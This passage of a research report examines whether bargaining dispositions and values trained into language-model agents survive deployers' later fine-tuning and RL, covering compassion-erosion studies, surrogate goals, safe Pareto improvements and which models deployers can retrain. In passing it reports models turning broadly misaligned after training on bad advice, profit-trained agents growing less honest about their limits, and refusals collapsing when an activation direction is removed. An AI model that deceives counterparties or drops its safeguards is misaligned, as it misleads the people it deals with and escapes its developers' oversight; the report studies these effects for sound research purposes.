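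A second comparison in the same paper has a better control, a model trained on documents about urban density. The animal-trained model showed more compassion towards people than this control, although the animal documents never mentioned people, and the difference remained significant after instruction training. Some of the value therefore probably survived. But the document-trained model's fall from 76.8% to 47.9% shows that a small amount of training on a value can quickly lose most of its visible effect.

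### Overlap between the new data and the old value

The same research group, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, then tested whether the subject of the later training matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a Llama model that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 documents in mid-training. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answering questions, brainstorming and summarizing, and another on 5,000 coding examples. They trained two more copies, one for each subject, with RL on 1,500 examples. The table shows compassion scores on 30 questions in English.

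| Subject of later training | After supervised fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 65.2% | 30.3% |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 15.4% |

The model scored 60.2% before the later training. Supervised training on code did not change the score significantly, but supervised training on helpfulness lowered it by about 25 points. Seawell and colleagues suggest that later training weakens a value most when its data use the same parts of the model as the value does. Helpfulness examples involve giving advice and opinions, as the questions about animals do, whereas coding examples mostly do not. The researchers did not examine the models' internals to check this.

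The effect is large, and it held up in a second run and on questions in other languages, even though all the fine-tuning was in English. Its cause is less certain. The helpfulness examples came from a dataset with known errors, and the model trained on them fell from 56% to 22% on control questions, which check that it does not extend concern to things that plainly cannot feel. That drop looks like a general loss of ability. Because the study compared only two kinds of fine-tuning data, it cannot show whether helpfulness data are unusually harmful or coding data unusually harmless. The study also had no copy of the model trained without the compassion documents, so we cannot calculate a retained advantage.

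The paper's claims about moral reasoning in general deserve less weight because the results differed widely between two runs. The coding model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points on 67 scenarios in English in one run, but by only 2.8 points in another run on what appear to be the same scenarios.

Choosing an unrelated subject gave much less protection under RL. Training on code halved the compassion score, despite a KL penalty with a β of 0.1. That is 100 times the value Miceli-Barone and colleagues used when they trained agents for profit, though the comparison is rough because the reward scales may differ. The two RL runs used different models to score the answers, so the gap between their results may reflect the scoring as well as the subject.

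RL may not always be more destructive than supervised fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion, while RL with feedback from an AI judge did not. The judges used in the two studies' RL for helpfulness came from the same model family, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Differences in the prompts and the strength of the training are more likely explanations, but neither paper tested them.

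Overlap explains several of the other results reasonably well. Tice and colleagues' models kept their values through a large amount of training on code, and medical fine-tuning did the most harm to the trait-trained OpenAI model's medical advice. The chemistry experiment fits less well, since chemistry has little to do with moral choices. The change in answer format accounts for some of the loss in that experiment. Chemistry teaching is also mostly prose explanation, which may be closer to an assistant's everyday answers than code is.

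Shared subject matter cannot be the full explanation, however. Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. None of this advice concerned AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers, yet every model became broadly misaligned, an example of the emergent misalignment described earlier. The models pretrained on documents about good AI behaviour were no more resistant than the rest. This fits the earlier explanation that training on bad advice makes a model imitate a worse character, whatever the topic.

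This result also conflicts with OpenAI's, where the trait-trained model resisted the spread of misalignment from bad medical advice. The conflict may arise because the experiments differ in model size, the stage at which the models learned the value, and the teaching method. It may also arise because OpenAI compared its model with one from before RL. Tice and colleagues found no benefit when they compared models that had all been through the same post-training, which is the fairer test.

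### When the model learned the value

The studies differ on how early a developer has to start. Tice and colleagues found that timing made little difference. The post-trained model chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time when they added their documents throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when they added a tenth as many, and only after mid-training. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, reflections that appeared only in mid-training hardly affected the model's values. The advantage of starting early grew with scale. On dilemmas about AI risk, it was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of pretraining, and 19 points for the larger model with 500 billion tokens.

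The teams may disagree because their tests differed. The amount of pretraining does not explain the disagreement, since both used about 500 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents about each situation in their main test, and perhaps a model can learn late in training what an AI system does in a situation it has read about so often. Minder and colleagues tested dilemmas that their training never targeted. A late start might therefore be enough for familiar situations but not for new ones, though neither team tested this directly.

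Starting early was not enough either. At the end of pretraining, the model with early reflections scored only 52.1% on the constitution test, against 49.3% for the control. Most of its lead appeared after post-training on conversations in which the assistant expressed the same values. When Minder and colleagues used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead, early reflections gave little extra benefit on the AI risk dilemmas. Pretraining had apparently taught the model a character, which post-training then had to connect to the assistant. The researchers describe this connection as fragile, and a deployer's fine-tuning could weaken it.

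Early training also seems to protect only some kinds of behaviour. *Can Native Safety Travel?* reported that safe behaviour from pretraining lasts better under fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found this for choices between values but not for refusals, which collapsed in every model after the chemistry training. They found a similar split when they removed the direction in the activations that corresponds to refusal. The models lost their resistance to harmful requests, but those with early reflections still made better choices in the dilemmas. If bargaining resembles the dilemmas, a general tendency to weigh the other side's interests might outlast a fixed rule such as never asking for more than half.

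Compassion faded in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, while Tice and colleagues' alignment training held. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggested that the order of training was responsible, because they had taught compassion to models that were already assistants, whereas Tice and colleagues had started from base models. This explanation does not fit Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own results very well, since one of their experiments started from a base model and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced the model's compassion. The experiment in *Helpfulness Hurts* also started from a base model, and training on helpfulness had the same effect.

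The amount of training on the value is a more plausible reason. Tice and colleagues used about 500 million tokens of documents even when they added them late, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million and trained only a small adapter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also tested written answers, in which a model has to raise animal welfare unprompted, whereas Tice and colleagues asked models to choose between two options. A model that no longer raises a value unprompted may still act on it when given options. An agent in a negotiation has to write its own offers, so the fading in the compassion experiments may be the better guide to whether bargaining dispositions last.

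### Replaying the earlier training

Replay means mixing some of a model's earlier training data into its later training to keep it from forgetting what it learned. Minder and colleagues repeated their chemistry training, adding 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training to the 60,000 chemistry examples. The success rate of harmful requests returned to about 2% in every model, and most of the loss in values disappeared. Replay helped models with and without early reflections, so a developer could use it without changing pretraining.

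This is the least demanding protection in any of these studies. Suppose the caterer trains its agent on 850 messages about formatting invoices. If the developer had published suitable examples, the caterer would need to add only about 43 messages of fair bargaining to match the same rate, and it would lose nothing. Seawell and colleagues list replay among several remedies for the loss of compassion, but they did not test any of them.

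Replay would be much less effective against a deployer that wants its agent to bargain harder. A model can easily tell a chemistry question from a request for help with a crime, so it can learn a different response to each. But examples of fair and hard bargaining give different prices for the same situation. If 5% of the examples propose an equal split and the rest open at $1.05, supervised fine-tuning should produce an agent that proposes an equal split about 5% of the time. A deployer that wants harder bargaining would also have no reason to include the equal-split examples.

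Examples of how to handle disagreement about fairness would conflict less with the deployer's aim, because an agent can handle such disagreement and still bargain hard. A developer could therefore offer replay data that teach only this skill, and present the data as a way to lose fewer deals.

### Prospects for a bargaining disposition

A conciliatory disposition is most at risk when a deployer trains on negotiations, because that training changes the behaviour the developer wanted to preserve. The medical experiment suggests that broad training in good conduct does little to protect the targeted skill. The disposition is much more likely to survive if the deployer trains its agent on code or filling in forms, at least under supervised fine-tuning.

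Customer service and sales data fall somewhere between, and it is hard to predict which way they would shift a bargaining disposition. Helpfulness training may have weakened compassion for animals because the examples rarely expressed it. Conciliatory bargaining is closer to what such data reward, since a helpful assistant tends to agree with people. The sales dialogues that Sadab and colleagues used made an agent far more generous with its deployer's money. The kind of training that eroded compassion might therefore strengthen a conciliatory disposition.

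Fewer deployers would set out to remove a fairness-robust disposition, because it helps them close deals. But it is an unusual skill that ordinary data rarely include. It resembles compassion for animals, which faded when later examples neither opposed nor repeated it. A developer that taught the disposition with a few thousand documents should expect a modest amount of unrelated fine-tuning to remove most of the visible effect. Much more data, post-training that repeats the skill, and replay by cooperative deployers would each make it more likely to survive.

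The largest gap in this evidence concerns RL. Tice and colleagues did not use it, and Minder and colleagues name it as an open problem for values learned in pretraining. In both of Seawell and colleagues' RL runs, compassion fell sharply, although neither reward was designed to remove it. A deployer that trains for profit would use a reward that directly discourages concessions.

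## Dispositions that leave the deployer's bargaining power unchanged

A conciliatory agent makes unnecessary concessions, which give its deployer a reason to retrain it. A developer could instead train a disposition that limits the damage when bargaining fails without changing the agent's demands. A deployer should have less reason to remove such a disposition. The case for this approach is mostly theoretical. The main experiment with language models tested how to create the disposition but did not test whether it lasts.

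### Same demands, milder conflict

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds whatever strategies the parties started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country has a representative with an army, who decides whether to demand the desert or hold back. If only one representative demands it, their country gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each country gets 1. If both demand it, they fight a war and each country gets −3.

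The countries could agree to tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it still gave each country a payoff of −3. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But when both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1.

In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so both demand it in one case out of 16. Avoiding war in that case raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds, because they gain whenever there would have been a war and lose nothing otherwise. They also don't need to agree on a fair division. However, each country's instruction must apply only if the other country gives the same one, because if only one country left its army at home, it could lose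 5 while its rival gained 5.

Another approach is to simulate the conflict and honour the result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) suggests that two parties about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would. Suppose the territory is worth 100, one side would win 60% of the time, and each side would suffer 20 in damage from a war. The expected value of war is then 40 for the stronger side and 20 for the weaker one, while the expected value of the lottery is 60 and 40. Each side gains 20, so the stronger side keeps the same advantage.

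The same paper studies programs that can read each other's code and "renegotiate". Each program bargains as it otherwise would, but if they reach a result that is bad for both, each proposes a better one, and they adopt it if their proposals match. DiGiovanni's rule of thumb is that a program's proposal should leave the other side no better off than if that other side had given in completely.

In the earlier rice example, the caterer's agent insisted on $1.20 and the supplier's on $1.40, so they lost the whole surplus of $1 per kilogram. Under this rule, they could fall back on trading 80% of the order at $1.25. For each kilogram of the original order, the caterer would gain 60 cents and the supplier 20 cents, the same as each would have gained by accepting the other's price. Both would do better than with no deal, but neither would benefit from holding out. If the agents had insisted on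 $1.10 and $1.90, the rule would have saved only 20 cents of the dollar, so extreme demands would still lose them most of the surplus.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found that safe Pareto improvements were substantially more frequent and larger in randomly generated games when the parties could pay each other. If the parties can also trade with outsiders on the result, a safe Pareto improvement exists in essentially every game that is not constant-sum. But these methods require binding joint commitments, which deployers would have to agree on by contract and a developer could not simply train into a model.

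### A threat to burn money

A developer might be able to train a surrogate goal, which draws threats towards something harmless. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, the first published account, describes a hypothetical agent that comes to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone trying to extort the agent can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening the agent's life.

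*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of a rival that threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising. An agent with a surrogate goal takes a threat to burn $100 just as seriously.

Suppose the rival wants the caterer to give up a contract worth $300 to either of them, and the advertising would cost the caterer $500 in lost business. The caterer's agent gives in to 40% of such threats. When it refuses, the rival carries out the threat half the time. The table compares this agent with a conciliatory one, which gives in 80% of the time, and with one that has a surrogate goal and faces a threat to burn money.

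| Caterer's agent | Chance that the advertising runs | Caterer's average loss | Rival's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | $270 | $90 |
| Conciliatory | 10% | $290 | $230 |
| With a surrogate goal | 0% | $120 | $90 |

The conciliatory agent prevents most of the harmful advertising by paying the rival off. The agent with the surrogate goal prevents all of it, and the rival gains as much as it would from an ordinary agent.

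An agent known never to give in might do even better for the caterer. The rival would lose $50 on average from each threat, so it should stop making them. Baumann warns that such a policy could provoke threateners to punish it, and that the punishment would target what the agent's principal really cares about. A surrogate goal avoids this by leaving the threatener no worse off. A deployer confident that it can hold firm may not find this argument very persuasive.

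In this example the rival has no reason to prefer burning money to advertising, since both cost it $100 and work equally often. The agent therefore has to respond slightly more to the harmless threat. DiGiovanni describes this as a ratio. At a ratio of 1.1, a threat to burn $100 works as well as a threat of $110 in advertising. A higher ratio makes the rival more likely to switch, but also makes the caterer easier to extort. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the right ratio is hard to find when each side has private information. For example, a rival that owns a newspaper might be able to advertise cheaply without the caterer knowing.

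### Would a deployer keep it?

In the earlier game between deployers, a deployer facing a conciliatory counterparty gained 20 by replacing its own conciliatory agent with a hard one. Removing a surrogate goal brings no such gain, because an agent with the goal concedes no more than it would without it. In the threat example, if the caterer's agent lost its surrogate goal, the rival would go back to advertising and the caterer's average loss would rise from $120 to $270. A deployer that wants a hard bargainer could keep the surrogate goal and make the agent tougher in every other respect.

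This is a good argument that deployers won't remove the disposition on purpose if they understand it. But a caterer may rarely face extortion, so it may never notice the benefit. If it read a transcript in which its agent gave up a $300 contract because a rival had promised to burn its own money, it would probably think the agent was broken.

The argument is much weaker against accidental removal by reinforcement learning. Suppose the caterer trains its agent for profit against simulated rivals, some of which threaten to burn money. Giving in to that threat costs $300 and refusing costs nothing, so the training rewards the agent for ignoring it. With rewards measured in thousands of dollars and a KL penalty with a β of 0.1, the formula for further training gives these results:

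| Threat | Cost of giving in | Average cost of refusing | Rate of giving in before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $300 | $250 | 40% | 29% |
| Burning money | $300 | $0 | 40% | 3% |

A real rival that noticed the difference would go back to threatening advertising. The caterer benefits from a surrogate goal when the rival chooses its threat, before the agent responds. Training against rivals that never change their threats leaves that benefit out. To include it, the simulated rivals would have to choose their threats based on the agent's past responses. Honouring a simulated conflict has the same weakness, because a side that loses the lottery would earn more by breaking its promise.

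Baumann anticipated part of this problem, noting that an agent might want to remove its surrogate goal to avoid threats against it. He suggested that the agent could also care about keeping its goals unchanged, but a deployer's training could weaken that concern too.

If the deployer's training data contain no threats, keeping or losing the surrogate goal doesn't affect the agent's profit during training. Whether the goal survives would then depend on the side effects of training. The experiments on compassion for animals suggest that these effects can be large even when the new data are unrelated to the old value.

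### Would demands rise?

If conflict does less harm, each side may risk demanding more. Suppose the caterer notices that threats no longer hurt it much and has its agent give in only 20% of the time. Its average loss falls to $60, and the rival's gain falls from $90 to $20. The rival is now worse off than before the caterer adopted the surrogate goal, so it has a reason to go back to threatening to advertise, which the caterer still fears.

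In an April 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni replies that parties can refuse to take part in a safe Pareto improvement unless the other side keeps its demands unchanged. An agent satisfies "participation independence" if it makes the same demands whether or not its counterparty takes part. The counterparty's bargaining position is then no worse than if it had refused. In an earlier model by DiGiovanni and colleagues, participation independence and some assumptions about each side's beliefs are enough to make both sides want to take part.

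DiGiovanni also considers a stricter condition, "foreknowledge independence", which requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterparty would not take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% with that foreknowledge. It satisfies participation independence because it treats all counterparties alike. But the prospect of milder conflict has still raised its demands, so it will clash more often with counterparties that don't take part. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the stricter condition is necessary.

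Both conditions are hard for a developer to guarantee, because the deployer influences what the agent demands. DiGiovanni argues that an agent that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand has a reason not to provoke threats, because it cares about what is threatened. A developer can follow this order by training the goal first. But the deployer writes the system prompt afterwards, and since the deployer doesn't care whether a rival burns money, it can ask for tougher bargaining than it would otherwise have risked. Demands could also get tougher without anyone planning it, if deployers try several agents and keep whichever earns the most.

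### Would the other side believe it?

A surrogate goal works only if the rival believes the agent has it. If the rival doesn't, it will threaten advertising as before, and the caterer will be no worse off than without the goal, as long as the agent still responds to ordinary threats as usual.

Convincing the rival that an agent has a surrogate goal is difficult because people usually judge what an agent cares about by what it does. Baumann notes that a well-designed surrogate goal should hardly affect an agent's behaviour when nobody is making threats, so it leaves little evidence. The agent could demonstrate the goal by spending money to stop other people from burning theirs, but that would waste the deployer's resources.

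Counterparties might instead inspect the agent directly. DiGiovanni and colleagues' model assumes programs can read each other's code exactly, which is far from how companies deploy language models today. The 2026 agenda aims to relax this assumption and suggests that a surrogate goal might be easier to verify than a promise about how an agent would have bargained in other circumstances. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can check afterwards. But greater transparency could also make aggressive commitments more credible, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* acknowledges.

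Fine-tuning makes the problem worse. A rival may know which model the caterer's agent runs on, and that the model's developer trained it to have a surrogate goal, but not know whether the caterer has since retrained it. If retraining easily removes the goal, the rival has little reason to rely on it, even if the agent still has it. A surrogate goal therefore has to be durable to be of much use, whereas a conciliatory disposition benefits the agent's counterparties for as long as it lasts.

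### Surrogate goals in language models

Released models probably don't already have these dispositions. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore tried to add a surrogate goal to models that lacked one.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn an equal amount of money. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours or, in the other version, to burn the same sum. The researchers sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario and compared how often the altered agent gave in to the threat to burn money with how often the original agent gave in to the ordinary threat.

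The researchers first had to make the original models' behaviour suitable for the test. Some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made the two responses match trivially. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. They therefore added detailed instructions on when giving in is rational. A deployer's prompt could have the opposite effect if it tells an agent never to give in to any threat, because the surrogate goal would then serve no purpose.

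They tried four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning taught the model to respond to harmless threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
- Scaffolding, which is software that calls the model several times, used three separate prompts. The first detected a threat to burn money, the second rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and the third asked the model to respond to the rewritten version.
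- The last method used the same scaffolding with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match, with scaffolding a close second. The simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and scaffolding also did not detectably change how models responded to ordinary threats.

To look for side effects, the researchers used 1,216 other scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody was threatening to burn it. An agent with a well-designed surrogate goal should act in these scenarios as it did before it was given the goal.

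| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Typical change in the chance of acting to save money |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Scaffolding | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Scaffolding performed best overall because it had the fewest side effects. If the scaffold detects no threat to burn money, the model receives only the original request. Neither scaffolding nor fine-tuning noticeably reduced scores on general ability tests, but the simple prompt considerably lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some of them, mostly because the model refused more often.

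The fine-tuning results come from one old model, GPT-3.5, which the researchers trained in April 2024 on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its scaffolding results cover only 55 scenarios. Current models would probably handle all three steps better.

How durable the disposition is depends on where each method puts it. Fine-tuning puts it in the weights, where a deployer's training can change it. Scaffolding puts it in software around the model, which a deployer that runs its own agent can delete in a minute without any training. But scaffolding might survive retraining better. If the caterer retrains the model to be tougher, the software still turns each threat to burn money into an ordinary threat, so the tougher model responds to both kinds of threat the same way. This works as long as the first two steps still work, and the caterer could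 leave those to a separate model that it never retrains. Scaffolding therefore suits a deployer that wants to keep the disposition, but does almost nothing to stop a deployer from removing it.

Oesterheld and colleagues did not test whether any of this survives later training. They measured each agent right after altering it, and the extensions they propose concern more complicated threats and more parties. They also did not test whether real threateners would switch to the harmless threat.

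To measure the retained advantage, researchers could give the same profit training to a model with a surrogate goal and a control model without one, once in ordinary price negotiations and once against rivals that threaten to burn money. If the calculation above is right, the surrogate goal should fare much worse in the second case.

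## Records of access: which models deployers can retrain

Any deployer can write a system prompt, but a deployer can retrain a model only if it has the weights or if the company that holds them sells retraining as a service. In late 2026, OpenAI is closing its public fine-tuning service, while Microsoft is expanding what its customers can retrain. Any deployer with enough computing power can retrain open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

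### OpenAI's closing service

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the page on which the company announces retirements, gives three dates for closing the service:

- On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one.
- On 2 July, it also shut out organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs.

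Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they started from. For most, that will be on 14 January 2027, the date OpenAI announced in October for retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions. A model tuned on the last permitted day would therefore run for about a week, unless its owner arranged dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers in some cases. The timetable covers only self-serve fine-tuning, so it does not rule out private arrangements with large customers.

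By 2026 OpenAI's fine-tuning service covered only a few older models. Users wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that supervised fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 models and RL only for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide confirms the limit on RL. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026, so RL through this service presumably ended more than two months before the last supervised jobs.

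Customers with access needed little data to retrain a model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. If the caterer's human buyer sends five messages per negotiation and each message counts as one example, 10 to 20 negotiations would be enough for a first attempt. The guide also recommends writing a prompt that works well on a large model, saving that model's answers and training a smaller model on them. A deployer could use this method to make the smaller model bargain hard without being prompted to.

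RL suited haggling less well. The customer wrote a "grader" that supplied the reward, and the guide describes scoring individual answers to a fixed set of prompts. Liu and colleagues instead trained their buyer on whole negotiations against a seller that could walk away. A grader that rewarded only low offers would not account for lost deals. OpenAI also warned that the method could not help a model that never succeeded at the task before training.

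When OpenAI retires a model, it also removes whatever the deployer added by training. Suppose the caterer has trained GPT-4.1 mini to bargain hard. OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-6 Luna, which will have whatever bargaining disposition OpenAI's training gave it. The caterer will still have its transcripts, but from January it can use them with OpenAI's hosted models only in prompts, unless it has a private arrangement. GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months from the date in its version name, and GPT-5, which OpenAI is retiring on 11 December, 16 months. A developer that retires models this often has regular chances to restore a disposition that deployers have trained away.

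### Microsoft's expanding offer

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Foundry, and sets its own retirement dates for them. In a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers that they could keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and keep using the tuned models until 31 March 2027, 11 weeks after OpenAI stops running its own tuned versions. For the GPT-4.1 models, Microsoft promised a further year of use after training ends.

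Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed eleven models in May 2026, including the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini, and four open-weight models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The newest was GPT-5, which a few customers could train with RL in a private preview. At the end of that month, Microsoft made RL training of GPT-5 a supported product, though customers still needed approval (Microsoft, 2026).

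Some of Microsoft's terms discourage small deployers. It charges by the hour to host a tuned model, even when nobody uses it, and deletes a deployment that has been idle for more than 15 days. A caterer that buys rice once a month would have to redeploy its model for each purchase, although the tuned model would remain in storage. Microsoft also tells customers to use the system prompt they used in training, because the model may otherwise behave differently. This supports the earlier suggestion that a retrained agent might seem softer to a researcher who tests it without that prompt.

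In June, Microsoft introduced a more ambitious service. *Frontier Tuning* (Microsoft, 2026) describes RL on a company's own workflows, in a private preview that Microsoft's engineers run with the customer. By November, Foundry could apply RL to supported models using a customer's data, according to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI continuous improvement* (Dotson, 2026). Human experts can also rate an agent's actions, and each improved version becomes the baseline for the next.

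Such a loop could gradually weaken a disposition even if no one intended to remove it. A purchasing manager who gives high ratings to cheap purchases would be rewarding hard bargaining, whatever the stated aim of the training. The losses would also compound: if each round preserved 90% of the developer's remaining advantage over a control, only 35% would be left after ten rounds. The experiments on bargaining and other values mostly measured one or two rounds of later training, so they may be weak evidence about an agent that never stops learning.

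Microsoft has also begun to license the weights of its own MAI models. It is offering them at first only to companies that work with its engineers, according to Microsoft AI's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own*. Dobler (2026) reports in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* that customers may run the licensed weights only in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Customers can change the model, but this restriction leaves Microsoft with more control than the publisher of an open-weight model has.

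Google has also sold fine-tuning of some Gemini models through its cloud platform, and in 2024 Amazon began offering fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, through its own. Those models are now old, so the offers are weak evidence about which Google or Anthropic models a deployer can retrain in late 2026.

### Open-weight models

Nobody can close access to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The deployer can train it with any reward and any examples, omit the KL penalty, and keep the result indefinitely. Most experiments that trained agents to bargain used open-weight models, and the largest effects of RL came from Qwen models that a company could train on rented chips. OpenAI's timetable does not affect gpt-oss-20b, since its weights are already public.

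Companies also retrain one another's open models before deployers get them. Dotson reports that Microsoft built Decision-1.1, a model for making quick choices inside software, on Google's Gemma 4. If Google had trained a bargaining disposition into Gemma, that disposition would have to survive Microsoft's training and then any changes by Microsoft's customers, who might not know that Google had tried to shape how the model bargains.

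The table summarizes the routes with known terms.

| Model and route | Who can retrain it | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, through OpenAI | Recent users of tuned models, until 6 January 2027 | Until 14 January 2027 |
| o4-mini with RL, through OpenAI | Nobody, if OpenAI kept to its schedule | Until 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, through Microsoft | Existing customers, until at least the end of September 2026 | Until 31 March 2027 |
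| GPT-4.1 models, through Microsoft | Customers, until Microsoft retires the original models | One year after training ends |
| GPT-5 with RL, through Microsoft | Customers with Microsoft's approval | Not stated |
| Licensed MAI models | Selected Microsoft customers, in Azure only | Not stated |
| Open-weight models | Anyone with enough computing power | Indefinitely |

### What deployers use retraining for

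Most of the uses that Microsoft and its customers describe have little to do with negotiation. In Microsoft AI's examples, AT&T tuned a model to analyse its 5G network, Alaska Airlines tuned one to classify aircraft reports, and Woven by Toyota used fine-tuning to make its code fit a car-industry standard. Early customers of Frontier Tuning worked on tax advice, human resources and communication coaching. Microsoft chose these cases for publicity, though, and a company with a successful negotiating agent might prefer not to disclose how it trained the agent.

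Customer service comes somewhat closer. *Advancing Fine-Tuning in Azure AI Foundry* (AliciaFrame, 2025) reports that Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on examples to make its agents faster and more accurate. Such training might have unintended effects on concessions, like the effects of training on Sadab and colleagues' sales dialogues.

The deals that AI negotiators handle for Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone do not show which models the agents run on or whether anyone has retrained them. A supplier's contract with the agent's maker, or technical documentation from the maker, would be better evidence. Some commercial AI negotiators may also set prices with ordinary software and use a language model only to write the messages. In that case, the model's bargaining disposition would hardly affect the outcome.

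There is some reason to think most deployers don't change the weights. In Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101*, a company employee advises developers to test an existing model first and to skip training if it works. Many deployers presumably follow this advice, since prompting is cheaper, but only a count would show how many retrain.

A small number of customers can put a large volume of text through tuned models. The only figure on volume comes from a post by davevoutila, which says that "hundreds of customers" had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Even if there were 999 customers and only two trillion tokens, each customer would average about two billion tokens, enough for 200,000 negotiations of 10,000 tokens each. The post does not give the total for untuned models, so the share that passed through tuned ones is unknown.

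### What developers allow

Anthropic's constitution requires honesty and consideration towards the other party but allows hard bargaining on a deployer's behalf. When negotiating for the caterer, Claude may open at $1.05, concede slowly and walk away from a poor offer. It should not tell the supplier that the caterer's limit is $1.20 when it is $2.00.

If other developers prohibit the same things, their rules will do little to preserve a conciliatory disposition, because a deployer can remove it without asking the model to do anything forbidden. The rules matter more for honesty. Training Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents for profit made them less honest about their own limits, so a deployer with a legitimate aim could break an honesty rule by accident.

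Companies that sell fine-tuning can also check what customers do with it. OpenAI screened training data for safety automatically, and Microsoft runs safety evaluations before it lets a customer use a model from a paused training job. There is no obvious reason why a check for dangerous content would reject transcripts of a buyer who haggles well. A developer would need a bargaining test to detect a change in how a model bargains. Microsoft released an open-source one, SocialReasoning-Bench, in May 2026. It scores both whether an agent got a good deal and whether it negotiated reasonably. A developer could require a minimum score for reasonable negotiation before a tuned model goes into use, but a deployer could also use the deal score to choose its toughest agent.

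The developer of an open-weight model can write similar conditions into the licence, but it can't screen the fine-tuning data or test the retrained agent, and it may never learn that the agent exists.

### How many negotiations a disposition reaches

Deployers' ability to retrain a model affects counterparties because it affects the share of negotiations in which an agent still bargains as its developer intended. The numbers below are invented to show how that share depends on what deployers do, and they assume that every agent started with the disposition.

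| Treatment by the deployer | Share of negotiations if few deployers retrain | Share if many retrain | Chance that the agent still bargains as trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 70% | 20% | 1 |
| Prompted | 25% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Retrained | 5% | 40% | 0.1 |

If few retrain, the share of agents that keep the disposition is

0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.905

or 90.5%. If agents meet at random, both sides keep it in 0.905², or 82%, of negotiations. If many retrain, 56% of agents keep it, and both sides do in only 31% of negotiations.

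The figure for pairs applies if a disposition works only when both agents have it. But a fairness-robust agent may sometimes prevent a breakdown alone, by accepting the other side's standard. At least one of the two agents keeps the disposition in 99% of negotiations if few deployers retrain, and in 81% if many do. Widespread retraining therefore affects far fewer negotiations if only one agent needs the disposition than if both do.

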